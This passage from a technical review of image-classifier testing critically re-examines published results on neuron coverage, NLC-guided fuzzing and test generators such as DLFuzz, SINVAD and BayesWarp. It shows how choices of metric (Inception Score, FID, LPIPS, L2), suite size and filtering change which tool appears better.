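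They then correlated coverage, at four thresholds, with three qualities of a test suite: the share of images on which the attack succeeded, naturalness as measured by the Inception Score and FID, and how evenly the network's predictions were spread over the classes. They counted a result in favour of coverage only if the correlation was at least 0.7 in the desired direction.

| Quality of the suite | Correlations in favour of coverage | Correlations against it, of any strength |
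|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of predictions | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The average attack success rate fell from 65% without the new term to 35% at its highest weight. The spread of predictions suffered for an understandable reason. Images of an 8 activate more of an MNIST network's neurons than other digits do, so a search can raise coverage by making digits look more like an 8 to the network. In one run with 30 digits per class, coverage rose by about 40% and the network called 45% of the digits an 8. (The paper gives this set an evenness of 0.26, but by its own formula the value can't be below 0.30 when one class has 45% of the predictions.)

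The researchers sensibly left MNIST out of the naturalness scores because the Inception network was trained on photographs with foregrounds and backgrounds.

### Where the 44 unfavourable correlations come from

Excluding MNIST leaves four networks, which yield the 64 correlations when combined with two attacks, four thresholds and two scores. Half of these correlations come from networks that steer cars rather than classify images.

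| Network | Inception Score falls as coverage rises | FID rises as coverage rises | Unfavourable in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet56 (CIFAR-10) | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 11 of 16 |
| DenseNet121 (CIFAR-10) | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 7 of 16 |
| DAVE2 (driving) | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 11 of 16 |
| DAVE2-N (driving) | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 15 of 16 |

For the two image classifiers, 18 of 32 correlations are unfavourable, which is close to an even split. The other 26 come from the steering networks. The Inception Score is also a poor measure for driving images because it rises with the variety of ImageNet classes, and every frame from a front camera shows much the same kind of scene.

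The 64 correlations aren't independent evidence, because they come from only eight groups of suites, one for each combination of network and attack. Each group yields eight correlations, since the same suites are measured at four thresholds and with two scores.

The count of 44 includes every correlation with an unfavourable sign, however weak. Harel-Canada and colleagues say they discount results that are not statistically significant, and that more than half of the PGD results are not. There are 32 PGD correlations, so at least 17 are insignificant. Only 8 of the 32 are favourable, so at least 9 of the 44 unfavourable correlations must be insignificant.

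Strong correlations are a better guide. Ten of the 64 are strong and unfavourable, and one is strong and favourable. Four of the ten involve classifiers, and all four come from ResNet56 with the CW attack. There, both scores worsen as coverage rises at the three thresholds above zero, with correlations of −0.59 to −0.87 for the Inception Score and 0.59 to 0.76 for FID.

### Two scores that disagree

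For DenseNet121 with the same CW attack, the result depends on the score.

| Threshold | Correlation of coverage with Inception Score | Correlation of coverage with FID |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | −0.23 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.35 |

Higher coverage is associated with more natural images according to the Inception Score, but with slightly less natural ones according to FID at three of the four thresholds. A plausible explanation is that noise led the Inception network to assign the images to more varied classes, which would raise the Inception Score while moving the features away from those of the real images. The two metrics disagree most for DAVE2-N with CW at a threshold of 0, where coverage correlates at 0.56 with the Inception Score and at 0.88 with FID.

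Harel-Canada and colleagues call the Inception Score results mixed but write that raising coverage "invariably" raises FID. In their table, however, eight of the 32 correlations between coverage and FID are negative. Four of these come from PGD and are no larger than 0.14 in magnitude, so they are probably noise. The other four come from CW and range from −0.18 to −0.31.

Whether those four are significant depends on how many suites each correlation is based on. Six layers, seven weights and three attack settings would give 126 suites, which would make all four just about significant or better. But then far fewer than half of the PGD results would be insignificant. If each correlation were based on few enough suites to fit the statement about PGD results, about 30, none of the eight negative correlations would be significant. "Invariably" could then be defended as a description of the significant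 results, but not of the whole table.

### How far coverage moved

The attacks raised coverage on CIFAR-10 only slightly. At a threshold of 0.2, the largest increases were from 12.9% to about 14.7% for DenseNet121 and from 26.9% to about 30.0% for ResNet56. At a threshold of 0, DenseNet121 started at 96.46%, and the largest gain was about 330 of its 563,210 neurons. The correlations of 0.57 and −0.23 in the first row of the DenseNet121 table were computed from differences of that size, so they don't show what would happen to the images if a tool raised coverage substantially.

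A correlation also can't separate the effect of coverage from that of the method used to raise it. With a large $\lambda$, the CW attack gives relatively little weight to keeping the change small, so the image can drift further from its seed regardless of coverage. With PGD, the correlations pool suites with different limits on pixel change. A looser limit allows more noise and may also activate more neurons, which would produce a correlation even if the coverage term had no effect. Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge that they show correlation, not causation, and that another method might produce natural images with high coverage.

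The images were far from natural even without the coverage term. The L-infinity limits for PGD were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 of the pixel range (26 to 77 grey levels out of 255). In the labelling study by Sharif and colleagues, a limit of 0.1 made people mislabel more of the photographs. The experiment therefore mostly compares images that were already noisy with even noisier ones. No people labelled the experiment's images, so some of the attack's successes may be images that a person couldn't have classified either.

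### An FID of 0.10

To illustrate the scores, Harel-Canada and colleagues print two of their suites:

| Suite | Neuron coverage at 0.2 | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 33 | 0.29 | 1.97 | 0.10 |
| No. 140 | 0.33 | 1.48 | 2.96 |

They describe both suites as noticeably distorted and the second as clearly less natural. The scores rank the suites in the same order, but the FID values are surprisingly small. In Parmar and colleagues' test, JPEG compression alone gave an FID of about 21. A set of 100 images compared with an independent reference set would score far above 3 even if the images were perfectly realistic.

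The reference set was probably the suite's seeds, since the paper explains a low FID as a small distance "from the original images". Using the seeds would remove most of the sample-size bias, but the scores would measure only how far the attack moved the images.

Even so, an FID of 0.10 is hard to reconcile with visible distortion if the researchers used the standard 2,048 features. The paper refers to the final pooling layer, but the program it cites, pytorch-fid, can also use earlier layers with as few as 64 features, where distances can be much smaller. The text doesn't settle which layer they used, so anyone reusing these values should first check the published code for the layer and the reference set. If they used an early layer, FID mainly measured noise and texture. The ranking of the two suites could still be right, but the values would not be comparable with ordinary FIDs.

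The same paper compares its suites with those of *DeepXplore* and DeepTest, another coverage-guided tool. It reports that its average FID is 458 and 3,887 times "higher" than theirs, and offers this as evidence that its images are far more natural. The researchers almost certainly meant "lower", because a higher FID means less natural images. They also found that the two rival tools had turned many driving scenes completely white, which should give those tools a very high FID, not one hundreds of times lower than that of a set of noisy road scenes.

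Even when corrected, the comparison provides little evidence about coverage. *DeepXplore* and DeepTest change brightness and other properties of the whole picture, whereas CW and PGD are designed to keep every pixel close to its original value. The huge ratios may come mostly from that difference.

### Fuzzing under eleven kinds of coverage

Yuan and colleagues agree that counting single neurons is a poor guide, and propose Neural Coverage (NLC) instead. For each layer, NLC measures how much the neurons' outputs vary over the test suite, alone and together. With $m_l$ neurons in layer $l$ and $\text{cov}_l(i,j)$ for the covariance of neurons $i$ and $j$, it is

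$$\text{NLC} = \sum_l \frac{1}{m_l^2} \sum_{i,j} \big|\text{cov}_l(i,j)\big|$$

They compared it with ten other criteria by fuzzing, which means generating tests through repeated random changes:

1. Pick an image from a pool, which at first holds 1,000 seeds from the test set.
2. Change it at random, for example by altering the contrast, rotating it, blurring it or giving it the look of a painting.
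3. Keep the result if it passes DeepHunter's filter on pixel changes and raises coverage. If not, try again, up to 50 times.
4. Add the kept image to the pool and repeat, for 10,000 rounds or six hours.

Of the other criteria, NBC and SNAC detect outputs outside the range seen in training. TKNC and TKNP record which neurons are the most active in each layer. CC counts clusters of similar activity, and LSC, DSC and MDSC measure how far the activity is from that of the training images. An eleventh criterion, KMNC, accepted no images. The results below are for a ResNet50 classifier, with rows ordered by the number of CIFAR-10 images.

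| Guidance | CIFAR-10: failures / images | Inception Score | FID | ImageNet: failures / images | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLC | 8,716 / 10,000 | 5.61 | 167.87 | 9,975 / 10,000 | 8.14 | 98.87 |
| Random changes | 4,730 / 10,000 | 5.08 | 185.59 | 6,448 / 10,000 | 8.05 | 131.85 |
| TKNP | 5,983 / 9,380 | 5.30 | 170.19 | 7,190 / 10,000 | 7.77 | 101.08 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,063 / 1,817 | 4.65 | 176.57 | 3,309 / 4,157 | 8.05 | 99.35 |
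| TKNC | 844 / 1,458 | 5.36 | 183.73 | 3,127 / 3,967 | 7.82 | 99.87 |
| DSC | 743 / 889 | 4.45 | 234.68 | 24 / 31 | 2.54 | 278.55 |
| MDSC | 210 / 284 | 2.96 | 279.24 | – | – | – |
| LSC | 73 / 93 | 2.64 | 350.67 | 7,246 / 10,000 | 7.74 | 100.38 |
| CC | 37 / 52 | 2.55 | 358.93 | 7,902 / 10,000 | 7.13 | 102.84 |
| NBC | 8 / 10 | 1.99 | 415.01 | 5 / 6 | 1.85 | 367.84 |
| SNAC | 5 / 8 | 2.70 | 469.29 | 8 / 10 | 2.62 | 372.49 |

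NLC found the most failures and had the best Inception Score and FID on both datasets. Yuan and colleagues conclude that NLC leads to the most natural images.

But FID closely follows the size of the suite. On CIFAR-10, it rises with each row down the table, except for the random run. The scores in the lowest rows come from eight and ten images, too few to support any conclusion about naturalness.

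LSC and CC show the effect most clearly. On CIFAR-10, LSC kept 93 images and CC kept 52, and both had FIDs above 350. On ImageNet, each kept 10,000 images and had an FID within four points of the best. Yuan and colleagues attribute the poor scores of LSC and related criteria to the selection of images unlike the training data, which may lead to unrecognisable pictures. If that were the main reason, LSC should also have scored badly on ImageNet.

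Suite size may even have decided which criterion came first on ImageNet. NLC beat plain neuron coverage by 0.48 points of FID, but its suite had 10,000 images and the other had 4,157. A difference in suite size can easily change FID by half a point.

### The random run without a filter

Two of the large ImageNet runs, NLC and random changes, have the same number of images, so suite size does not explain the difference between their FIDs, which are 98.87 for NLC and 131.85 for random changes. The random run had neither the coverage check nor the filter, so the 33-point gap combines the effect of NLC with the effect of the filter.

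The other runs suggest that the FIDs depended mostly on the filter. On ImageNet, all six filtered runs with thousands of images have FIDs between 98.9 and 102.8, whichever criterion guided them.

Fuzzing guided by TKNP comes close to the missing baseline, a random run with the filter on. TKNP coverage rises whenever an image produces a new pattern of highly active neurons. In another of the paper's experiments, with the same setting and network, all 50,000 noisy copies of 100 ImageNet photographs produced new patterns. Fuzzing guided by TKNP on ImageNet would therefore accept almost any image that passes the filter.

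| Run on ImageNet | Failures per 10,000 images | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes, no filter | 6,448 | 8.05 | 131.85 |
| TKNP, practically only the filter | 7,190 | 7.77 | 101.08 |
| NLC and the filter | 9,975 | 8.14 | 98.87 |

On this reading, the filter accounts for about 31 of the 33 points of FID, and NLC for about two. The Inception Score hardly distinguishes the runs, and the unfiltered images score higher than TKNP's. All three Inception Scores are also very low for ImageNet. Barratt and Sharma got more than 60 for unaltered photographs. Part of that difference may come from the choice of images, but a score of 8 doesn't indicate that these images look natural.

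NLC found far more failures than TKNP, and the filter can't explain the difference because both runs used it. Nobody checked whether people could still recognise the images, so it is unclear how many of the 9,975 failures are real mistakes. A fair test of the naturalness claim would need a random run with the filter, equal numbers of scored images from each run, and a stated reference set for FID, which the paper doesn't give.

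Guidance by plain neuron coverage gave a better FID than random changes on both datasets, but this doesn't refute Harel-Canada and colleagues, because the filter was active in only one of the two runs. Neuron coverage also had the worse Inception Score on CIFAR-10, 4.65 against 5.08 for random changes.

### A critical review of NLC

In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) object to NLC as a coverage criterion mainly because adding a test can lower it. For example, if a neuron outputs 10 for one image and −10 for another, the variance is 100. Adding two images with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, although the larger suite still tests everything the smaller one did.

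Yuan and colleagues tried to avoid this by updating NLC only when the update would increase it, but this makes the result depend on the order of the images. In this example, NLC ends at 100 if the images with 10 and −10 come first and at 62.5 if they come last. When Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times, the lowest NLC was up to 10.4% below the highest. They also object that NLC has no maximum, so it can't be used to decide when to stop testing, and that over 89% of its value comes from the last layer.

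Kim and colleagues' other criticisms concern the experiments in which Yuan and colleagues assumed that one test suite should have higher coverage than another. For example, Yuan and colleagues assumed that the ordinary test set should score higher than one with small adversarial changes that don't change the predictions. Kim and colleagues made 101 faulty versions of a network by planting artificial faults. The slightly altered images exposed 46 of these and the ordinary test set exposed 44, so the assumption isn't safe.

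None of this bears directly on the naturalness results. Kim and colleagues call the fuzzing study "properly-designed" and set it aside, so they don't recompute the Inception Score or FID. That description seems too generous, given that the random run was unfiltered and the suites ranged from 6 to 10,000 images.

Two of their findings still affect how to interpret the fuzzing results. Because NLC depends on order, a second fuzzing run could keep different images even from the same candidates. If the last layer dominates NLC, the search mainly rewards images that spread out the classifier's final outputs, its raw class scores. This could help explain why NLC finds so many failures. It might also raise the Inception Score on ImageNet, where the classifier under test and the Inception network use the same classes, without making any image look better.

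### What the scores settled

The Inception Score and FID support a narrow version of the case against neuron coverage. With one of the two CIFAR-10 classifiers and one of the two attacks, suites with higher coverage had clearly worse values on both scores. The steering networks mostly show the same pattern, but the Inception Score means little for their images. These results are reason enough to distrust a tool that raises coverage in this way unless someone looks at its images, but they don't show that high coverage makes images unnatural in general.

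The fall in attack success and the very large number of predicted 8s would support the wider case against using neuron coverage as a target even without the paper's Inception Scores and FIDs.

The claim that NLC produces more natural images is weaker. On ImageNet, NLC scores only slightly better than the other large filtered runs, and suite size or chance could explain the difference. It also scores better than random changes, but the random run had no filter. NLC's high failure count is more interesting, and the next step is to show people a sample of the images that caused those failures.

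## How the choice of metric changes which test generator looks better

Developers of a new test generator usually compare it with older tools and choose which measures to report. The ranking of two tools can reverse when someone picks another measure, or when two research groups interpret the same measure in opposite ways.

### Small changes as an advantage

*DLFuzz* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) presents its tool as an improvement on DeepXplore, partly because it changes images less. The paper measures the L2 distance between failure-inducing images and their seeds, using 20 random seeds for each of six networks. On two MNIST networks, the average distance was 8.26 for DeepXplore and about 0.27 for DLFuzz. On three ImageNet networks, it was 0.082 for DeepXplore and between 0.010 and 0.017 for DLFuzz. Over all six networks, DLFuzz's changes were 90% smaller on average.

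The ImageNet distances can't be plain L2 values on a scale from 0 to 1. An L2 distance of 0.082 spread over a 224 by 224 colour photograph would change each value by about a twentieth of a grey level, which nobody could see, yet Guo and colleagues describe DeepXplore's changes as visible. They probably scaled the distance in some way.

Riccio and Tonella later showed people failures from both tools. The assessors confirmed more of DLFuzz's failures than DeepXplore's on MNIST and ImageNet, but fewer on SVHN.

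Guo and colleagues also looked at all 366 of DLFuzz's failures themselves and found none that had changed identity. They don't report the same check for DeepXplore, so the check can't be used to compare the two generators.

DeepXplore's larger distances are partly deliberate. *DeepXplore* describes its changes as realistic, visible differences and treats a higher L1 distance as greater diversity. DeepXplore would rank first if the L2 distances above were judged the same way.

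### Four tools on three datasets

Mzoughi and colleagues used both kinds of reading in one study. They compared four tools:

- DeepHunter changes images at random and filters the results by L0 and L-infinity.
- DeepFault looks for neurons whose activity is linked to wrong predictions, then alters the pixels to make those neurons more active, within an L-infinity limit.
- AdvGAN trains a network that takes an image and produces, in one step, a change to add to it.
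- SINVAD searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder (VAE).

The researchers tested one classifier per dataset: LeNet-5 for MNIST, VGG16 for CIFAR-10 and EfficientNetB3 for ImageNet. For each dataset, they took 1,000 correctly classified test images as seeds, split them into ten groups of 100, and ran every tool with its default settings on each group. DeepHunter and DeepFault have several modes, so they averaged the results across modes.

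They measured naturalness by LPIPS, where lower is better, and diversity by L2 distance from the seed, where higher is better. They treated a high average L2 as a sign of strong changes and a high standard deviation in L2 as a sign of varied ones.

| Dataset | Tool | Seeds with a failure | Images that fail | LPIPS | Average L2 | Standard deviation of L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepHunter | 71.4% | 38.2% | 0.45 | 2.50 | 0.64 |
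| MNIST | DeepFault | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.017 |
| MNIST | AdvGAN | 99.1% | 99.1% | 0.12 | 3.83 | 0.52 |
| MNIST | SINVAD | 89.0% | 89.0% | 0.29 | 9.41 | 1.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepHunter | 72.0% | 6.0% | 0.23 | 4.47 | 1.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFault | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0.61 | 7.85 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | AdvGAN | 83.8% | 83.8% | 0.29 | 5.34 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | SINVAD | 52.3% | 80.2% | 0.56 | 28.75 | 4.93 |
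| ImageNet | DeepHunter | 34.0% | 2.3% | 0.22 | 12.26 | 4.56 |
| ImageNet | DeepFault | 42.6% | 42.6% | 0.44 | 5.79 | 0.3 |
| ImageNet | AdvGAN | 32.0% | 32.0% | 0.30 | 1.28 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet | SINVAD | 100% | 100% | 0.94 | infinite | 0.0 |

SINVAD has the largest average L2 on every dataset. Mzoughi and colleagues therefore call it the most diverse tool on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it would rank last under the rule Guo and colleagues used.

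Tools that make larger changes also tend to have worse LPIPS, but the link is weak. Of the six pairs that the four tools form on each dataset, the tool with the larger L2 has the worse LPIPS in five on CIFAR-10, four on ImageNet, and three on MNIST, which is no better than chance.

DeepHunter accounts for much of the mismatch on MNIST. It changed the digits less than AdvGAN or SINVAD did when measured by L2, but it had the worst LPIPS. LPIPS scales the feature vector at each position to the same length, so faint noise on a blank background may count for more in LPIPS than in L2.

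DeepFault has the second-best LPIPS on MNIST, mostly because it barely altered the digits. It caused a failure for only 1% of the seeds.

Mzoughi and colleagues observe that tools which cause more failures tend to produce less natural images. On ImageNet, ranking the tools by share of failing images exactly reverses their ranking by LPIPS. On MNIST, however, AdvGAN has both the most failures and the best LPIPS.

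The L2 values are safest to compare within one dataset. Mzoughi and colleagues describe the measure as the average L2 distance between images, but their printed formula averages over pixels, which would give a different scale. The infinite value for SINVAD must come from a failed calculation, because images with finite pixel values can't be infinitely far apart.

### Why SINVAD ends up far from its seeds

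Kang and colleagues designed SINVAD to search among realistic images, so its position at the bottom of a distance ranking looks odd. The explanation is that the tool keeps images close to the seed in latent space, not in pixels. With $E$ for the VAE's encoder, $i_0$ for the seed and $i$ for a candidate image, the search tries to make this value as small as possible:

$$f(i) = \begin{cases} \infty & \text{if the classifier gives } i \text{ and } i_0 \text{ the same label} \\ |E(i) - E(i_0)| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

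The search first adds noise to the seed's latent vector (400 numbers in the MNIST version). It then works much like the search by Maryam and colleagues, but keeps the vectors with the lowest values of $f$. The formula doesn't limit pixel changes, so a pen stroke can shift by a pixel, which is enough to make the L2 distance large.

A VAE also can't reproduce a seed image exactly. If SINVAD encoded a CIFAR-10 photograph and decoded it without changing the encoding, the result would be blurrier and already some distance from the original, whereas tools that edit pixels directly start at a distance of zero.

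Kang and colleagues would not regard a large pixel distance as a fault. They argue that small pixel changes seldom tell developers what to fix, because such changes are unlikely to appear in practice. In one experiment, they ran the same random search over raw pixels and over latent vectors, starting from random values each time, to find an image with a given surprise adequacy, a measure of how unusual the classifier's internal activity is. Both searches did about equally well, but the pixel search produced something like static and the latent search produced something like a digit.

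*Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, a longer article by Kang, Feldt and Yoo, reports a study in which more than 500 participants gave 18,000 ratings of 800 images, saying whether each looked like a certain pair of classes, such as 4 and 9. Participants found SINVAD's images more confusing than those of other techniques and took longer to judge them.

Kang and colleagues count this as a success because they were searching for images that confuse a classifier, and they think a realistic image of that kind should confuse people too. But if validity means that a person can confidently name the class, the validity of an image that looks like both a 4 and a 9 is doubtful at best. The ranking of tools can therefore depend on the question being asked, even when people judge the images.

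Mzoughi and colleagues could not adapt SINVAD's VAE to ImageNet images of 300 by 300 pixels, whereas Kang and colleagues had used ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 by 32. At the larger size, the tool produced invalid images, some of them plain black. The black images help explain why SINVAD has both the highest failure rate on ImageNet, 100%, and the worst LPIPS.

### BayesWarp and its rivals

Duan, Che and Yang (2026), in *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes*, present BayesWarp, a tool that changes only the parts of an image that seem to matter most to the classifier. It works in these steps:

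1. A saliency method estimates how strongly each pixel affects the prediction.
2. BayesWarp keeps the top tenth of the pixels, draws boxes around the clusters, merges boxes that lie close together, and stops when they cover 60% of the image.
3. It lays a coarse grid over this region and picks an amount to add to the pixel values in each cell, with smooth transitions between cells.
4. A statistical model predicts how well each of 32 candidate changes would work and how uncertain the prediction is. The tool tries the candidate with the best combination of expected success and uncertainty.
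5. When it has used up its budget for one wrong class, it returns to the seed and aims for another.

The search tries to raise the probability $p_t$ of the target class and lower the probability $p_o$ of the original class. Duan and colleagues weight the two with $\lambda = p_t/(p_t + p_o)$, which they describe as adaptive:

$$\lambda\, p_t - (1-\lambda)\, p_o = \frac{p_t^2 - p_o^2}{p_t + p_o} = p_t - p_o$$

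The weights cancel, and what remains is the plain difference between the two probabilities.

Duan and colleagues used 100 correctly classified training images per dataset as seeds, allowed 10,000 changes per seed, and repeated each experiment five times. They compared BayesWarp with ADAPT, SUNTest and NSGen, which all use neuron activity to guide the search. Some of these tools depend on settings for particular networks, so Duan and colleagues did not run every tool on every dataset. They call some results reference comparisons because they ran those tools under the conditions of the original papers.

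Each generated image's similarity to its seed is the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings. The table gives the share of failure-inducing images with high and low similarity for each rival method and for BayesWarp-S, the BayesWarp version that produced the most failures on four of the six networks.

| Tool | Datasets | Similarity of at least 0.8 | Similarity below 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | MNIST, ImageNet | 32.4% | 25.9% |
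| SUNTest | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 38.1% | 25.5% |
| NSGen | CIFAR-10, ImageNet | 57.7% | 17.6% |
| BayesWarp-S | all three | 71.3% | 7.3% |

These shares are averages over each tool's own datasets, so we can't use them to rank the rival tools. Suppose ADAPT and NSGen did equally well on ImageNet, each with 50% of its images above 0.8. If CLIP similarity were lower for digits, ADAPT might have 15% on MNIST while NSGen had 65% on CIFAR-10. The averages would then be 32.5% for ADAPT and 57.5% for NSGen. The gap in the table could arise this way even if neither tool were better.

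BayesWarp scores better than all three rival generators on both FID and CLIP similarity. Duan and colleagues show the rivals' FIDs in a chart but don't rank them by FID in the text, so the text doesn't confirm that the two measures order the rivals differently. It does suggest how they could. NSGen has mechanisms for preserving an image's meaning, which would keep its CLIP similarity high, but its focus on neurons may move the images away from the overall data distribution, which would raise its FID.

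The researchers also report FID for handwritten digits, though only as a relative indicator. This avoids a misleading comparison between digits and photographs, but it doesn't make the Inception features more suitable for digits.

The ranking also depends on the kind of coverage measured. On the LeNet-4 network for MNIST, BayesWarp-S reached a neuron coverage of 59.8%, below ADAPT's 74.6% and SUNTest's 71.3%. But its top-k neuron coverage, the share of neurons that are ever among the k most active in their layer, was 39.8%, above ADAPT's 25.6% and SUNTest's 22.8%.

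### A recent study without distance limits

Some researchers have stopped using pixel distances to decide which images to keep. In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) modified DeepHunter to apply effects such as fog, rain, blur and different lighting instead of random changes. They argue that limits on L0 or L-infinity suit security attacks but may exclude these effects, because weather and lighting alter most of an image.

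One study compared 84 combinations of dataset, coverage criterion and method of choosing seeds, but did not report L1, L2 or L-infinity distances, the Inception Score or FID. It ranked the combinations by other measures, such as running time and the share of seeds that led to a failure. That share averaged 78% for the study's own method of choosing seeds, 65% for DeepHunter's and 7% for that of TensorFuzz, an older tool.

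They also retrained the classifiers on the failures. Average accuracy on other fuzzed images rose from 2.8% to 80.4%, while accuracy on the original test images fell by an average of 0.37 percentage points. This result alone can't show that the images are natural, because a classifier can also learn to cope with artificial noise. The validity assessment of sampled images that the researchers publish with their data is therefore useful.

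### Published values side by side

The table below lists the CLIP shares and the published values for MNIST, the dataset most of these tools have in common. The values for DeepXplore and DLFuzz come from Guo and colleagues, those for DeepHunter, DeepFault, AdvGAN and SINVAD from Mzoughi and colleagues, and the rest from Duan and colleagues.

| Tool | L2 from the seed | LPIPS | FID | CLIP similarity of at least 0.8 | Comparable with |
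|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 8.26 | – | – | – | DLFuzz |
| DLFuzz | 0.27 to 0.28 | – | – | – | DeepXplore |
| DeepHunter | 2.50 | 0.45 | – | – | DeepFault, AdvGAN, SINVAD |
| DeepFault | 0.13 | 0.17 | – | – | DeepHunter, AdvGAN, SINVAD |
| AdvGAN | 3.83 | 0.12 | – | – | DeepHunter, DeepFault, SINVAD |
| SINVAD | 9.41 | 0.29 | – | – | DeepHunter, DeepFault, AdvGAN |
| BayesWarp-S | – | – | 52.8 (LeNet-4), 68.3 (LeNet-5) | 71.3%, three datasets | AutoAttack, by FID on LeNet-5 |
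| AutoAttack | – | – | 265.8 (LeNet-5) | – | BayesWarp-S, by FID on LeNet-5 |
| ADAPT | – | – | chart only | 32.4%, two datasets | none, because the datasets differ |
| SUNTest | – | – | chart only | 38.1%, two datasets | none, because the datasets differ |
| NSGen | – | – | not run on MNIST | 57.7%, two datasets | none, because the datasets differ |

The table's L2 distances for DeepXplore and SINVAD are similar, but they come from two studies that used different seeds and may have used different formulas, so they don't show that the tools change digits by similar amounts. No tool in the table has both a pixel distance and an FID, and none has an Inception Score.

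### Closeness to the seed or to real images

Ranking test generators by distance from the seed images can give a different order than ranking them by closeness to real images, because a harmless change can move an image far from its seed. Suppose, for example, that a single feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both the seeds and the real images. One tool adds 0.5 to every value. The average squared change and the Fréchet distance from the real images are both 0.25. Another tool turns every value $x$ into $-x$. The average squared change is 4, sixteen times as large, but the Fréchet distance is zero because the mean and standard deviation have not changed.

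SINVAD should look better under a metric that measures how close generated images are to real ones, because its search stays near what the VAE has learned from real images. Mzoughi and colleagues did not test this, because the metrics they used, LPIPS and L2, both compare an image with its seed.

Duan and colleagues compared BayesWarp-S with AutoAttack, a tool from security research, by FID, by the number of different wrong classes and by the effect of retraining. They deliberately left out the size of the change to the image, which matters most in an attack. BayesWarp-S scored better on all three measures, but a ranking by pixel distance might well favour AutoAttack.

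### The average image or the worst ones

On CIFAR-10, DeepHunter has a lower average L2 distance than AdvGAN (4.47 versus 5.34), but its distances vary much more. If the distances roughly follow a bell curve, about 8% of DeepHunter's images and 1% of AdvGAN's have an L2 above 7. A tester who wants the smallest typical change would choose DeepHunter, while one who wants to avoid large changes would choose AdvGAN.

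The CLIP comparison also depends on whether the tester looks at high or low similarity. SUNTest's share of high-similarity images is 5.7 percentage points larger than ADAPT's, but their shares of low-similarity images are practically the same. The low-similarity share is more useful to a tester who mainly wants to avoid badly altered images, provided that both tools ran on the same data.

### All outputs or only the failures

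Mzoughi and colleagues appear to have computed LPIPS and L2 over all the images each tool generated, including those the classifier got right. For most of their tools, this makes little difference on CIFAR-10 because at least 80% of the images caused failures. Only 6% of DeepHunter's images did, so its LPIPS of 0.23 mainly describes images that the classifier got right.

The failures could look much worse than that average. If they had an LPIPS of 0.6, about the same as DeepFault's images, the other 94% would need to average only 0.21 to give the published value. On ImageNet, where 2.3% of DeepHunter's images failed, an LPIPS of 0.9 for the failures would be just as consistent with the published value. DeepHunter ranks first for naturalness on both datasets, but it might lose that rank if the researchers scored only the failures.

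The ranking can also reverse depending on how researchers count failures. DeepHunter found a failure for 72% of its CIFAR-10 seeds, against 52% for SINVAD, but as a share of generated images, SINVAD's failure rate was 80% and DeepHunter's was 6%. Making many attempts on each seed improves a tool's result on the first measure but worsens it on the second.

### Unequal numbers of images and seeds

A tool's average distance depends on how many failures it finds from each seed, because some seeds need larger changes than others. Suppose a classifier fails on one seed after a change with an L2 distance of 0.1, and on another only after a change of 1. A tool that finds one failure from each seed has an average of 0.55. If another tool finds the same two failures and eight more from the easy seed, also at 0.1, its average falls to 0.19. A tool that finds only one failure, from the easy seed, gets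 the best average, 0.1, despite finding the fewest failures.

DLFuzz can report several failures per seed. On two MNIST networks, it found 47 and 54 failures from 20 seeds, while DeepXplore found 20. Easy seeds may therefore have lowered DLFuzz's average distance by being counted more than once, but this is unlikely to explain a thirtyfold difference.

FID also has less sample-size bias for a larger suite, and the number of different seeds matters as much as the number of images. On LeNet-4, ADAPT found failures for 21 of the 100 seeds and BayesWarp-S for 47. Even if both tools damaged their images equally, ADAPT's suite would probably get a higher FID because its images come from fewer real digits.

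Duan and colleagues also ran BayesWarp-S with random sampling in place of its guided search. This version found failures for only 3 to 5 of the 100 seeds, yet its FID was only 8 to 13 points higher than the full tool's. Variants of so few seeds should score far worse against a broad set of real images. The reference images may have been the seeds themselves or images from the same class, which would explain the small difference. The paper describes the reference once as the original input data and once as the original seed class.

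In that experiment, the failure count for random sampling also equals 5% of the full tool's count on all six networks, to the last printed digit. Six separate measurements would be very unlikely to agree so exactly, so I would not base a comparison on these counts until the researchers explain the match.

A fairer comparison would use only the seeds for which both tools find a failure, and take one failure per seed from each tool. Both suites would then have the same size and the same mix of classes, and neither tool could improve its average by avoiding hard seeds. The tester would still have to report separately how many seeds each tool found no failure for, because the comparison leaves those seeds out.
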